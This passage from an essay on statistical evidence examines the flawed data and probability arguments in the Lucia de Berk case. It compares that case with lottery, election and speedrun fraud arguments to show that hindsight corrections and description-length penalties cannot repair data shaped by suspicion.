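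The worst problem was the data. Nobody had formally defined an incident. Staff relied partly on memory, and they knew whom the investigators suspected. According to Gill and colleagues, investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relabelled others without clear reasons. The investigators also missed that the same ward had had even more incidents two years before. The ward had a different name then, and the hospital's director didn't mention those incidents. *Lying Statistics Damn Nurse Lucia de B* adds that the data left out three other hospitals where de Berk is supposed to have worked.

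A few missing records can make a large difference. Suppose staff had overlooked eight incidents in the 887 shifts when de Berk was absent, fewer than one per hundred shifts. She would then have been present at 8 of 16 incidents. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 9 million for the original count, and it becomes 0.014 after Elffers's correction for 27 nurses.

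A Bayesian analysis could not correct the flaws in such data. The econometrician Aart de Vos started with odds of 1 in 100,000 that she was guilty and multiplied them by likelihood ratios for four pieces of evidence, including 7,000 for the incidents on her shifts. He got odds of 8.75 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of about 90 per cent, which is too low for a conviction. Meester and colleagues think these numbers are hard to justify. If the shift data are worthless, the 7,000 should be replaced by 1, and the odds of guilt fall to 1 to 800.

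The courts later claimed to have dropped the calculation, but their verdict still relied on the coincidence being "very improbable". After a review of the case and new medical evidence about the baby's death, a court acquitted de Berk in April 2010. In 2022 the Royal Statistical Society published guidance on such cases, *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?*, which urges investigators to consider innocent explanations for a cluster of deaths and to consult statisticians early. It also recommends that the people who decide which deaths are suspicious not know who was on duty.

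### Why a short description would not have helped

The table compares five of these arguments by subtracting the correction for hindsight from the evidence, both measured in bits. It leaves out the Russian elections because the simulations give only an upper limit.

| Argument | Evidence | Correction | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida: 57 Play 4 wins from 175,000 tickets | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| Ontario: instant tickets, least favourable assumptions | 42 | 0 | 42 |
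| Sevastopol: three round ratios | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Dream: pearls and rods, by the moderators' final figure | 68 | 26 | 43 |
| De Berk: children's hospital, correcting for 27 nurses | 23 | 5 | 18 |

*Figures are rounded.*

The correction for hindsight mattered most in Florida, where it removed more than half of the evidence, and in Sevastopol, where a somewhat larger correction would have left no convincing evidence. It hardly mattered in Ontario. But the correction doesn't distinguish the unsound argument, the case against de Berk, from the others. After correction, that case has almost as many bits of evidence as the one in Florida and more than the one in Sevastopol.

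Requiring succinctness would not have separated them either, because "one nurse was on duty at every incident" is about as simple as "ticket sellers win too often". If the language includes a list of the ward's nurses, picking out de Berk takes fewer than five bits, which is exactly Elffers's correction. Spelling out the sentence about the nurse at 4.75 bits per character instead takes about 185 bits. A penalty that large would defeat the case against her, but it would also defeat every other argument in the table.

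The arguments differ much more in their null hypotheses and their data. The rules of Play 4 and the code of *Minecraft* fix the chances exactly, and the model of Russian elections gives each polling station its own rates. In Ontario the expected number of wins was uncertain, so Rosenthal tried a range of values that included unlikely ones. Elffers assumed all nurses and all shifts were alike. The other investigators also used records that existed before anyone had a suspect, or that officials had compiled for another purpose. In de Berk's case, suspicion of her helped determine which events counted as incidents. A penalty for description length can't correct for that, because it takes the record of outcomes as given.

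Fresh data provided a better check than any correction. The excess of whole percentages in Russia appeared again in 2016, 2018 and 2020. After studying Ontario, Rosenthal examined Nova Scotia and found that store owners had won 22 of 448 major prizes, where he would have expected just over one. In de Berk's case, the closest thing to fresh data was the Red Cross Hospital record, which gave a probability of 0.022, but investigators had assembled it after she became a suspect.
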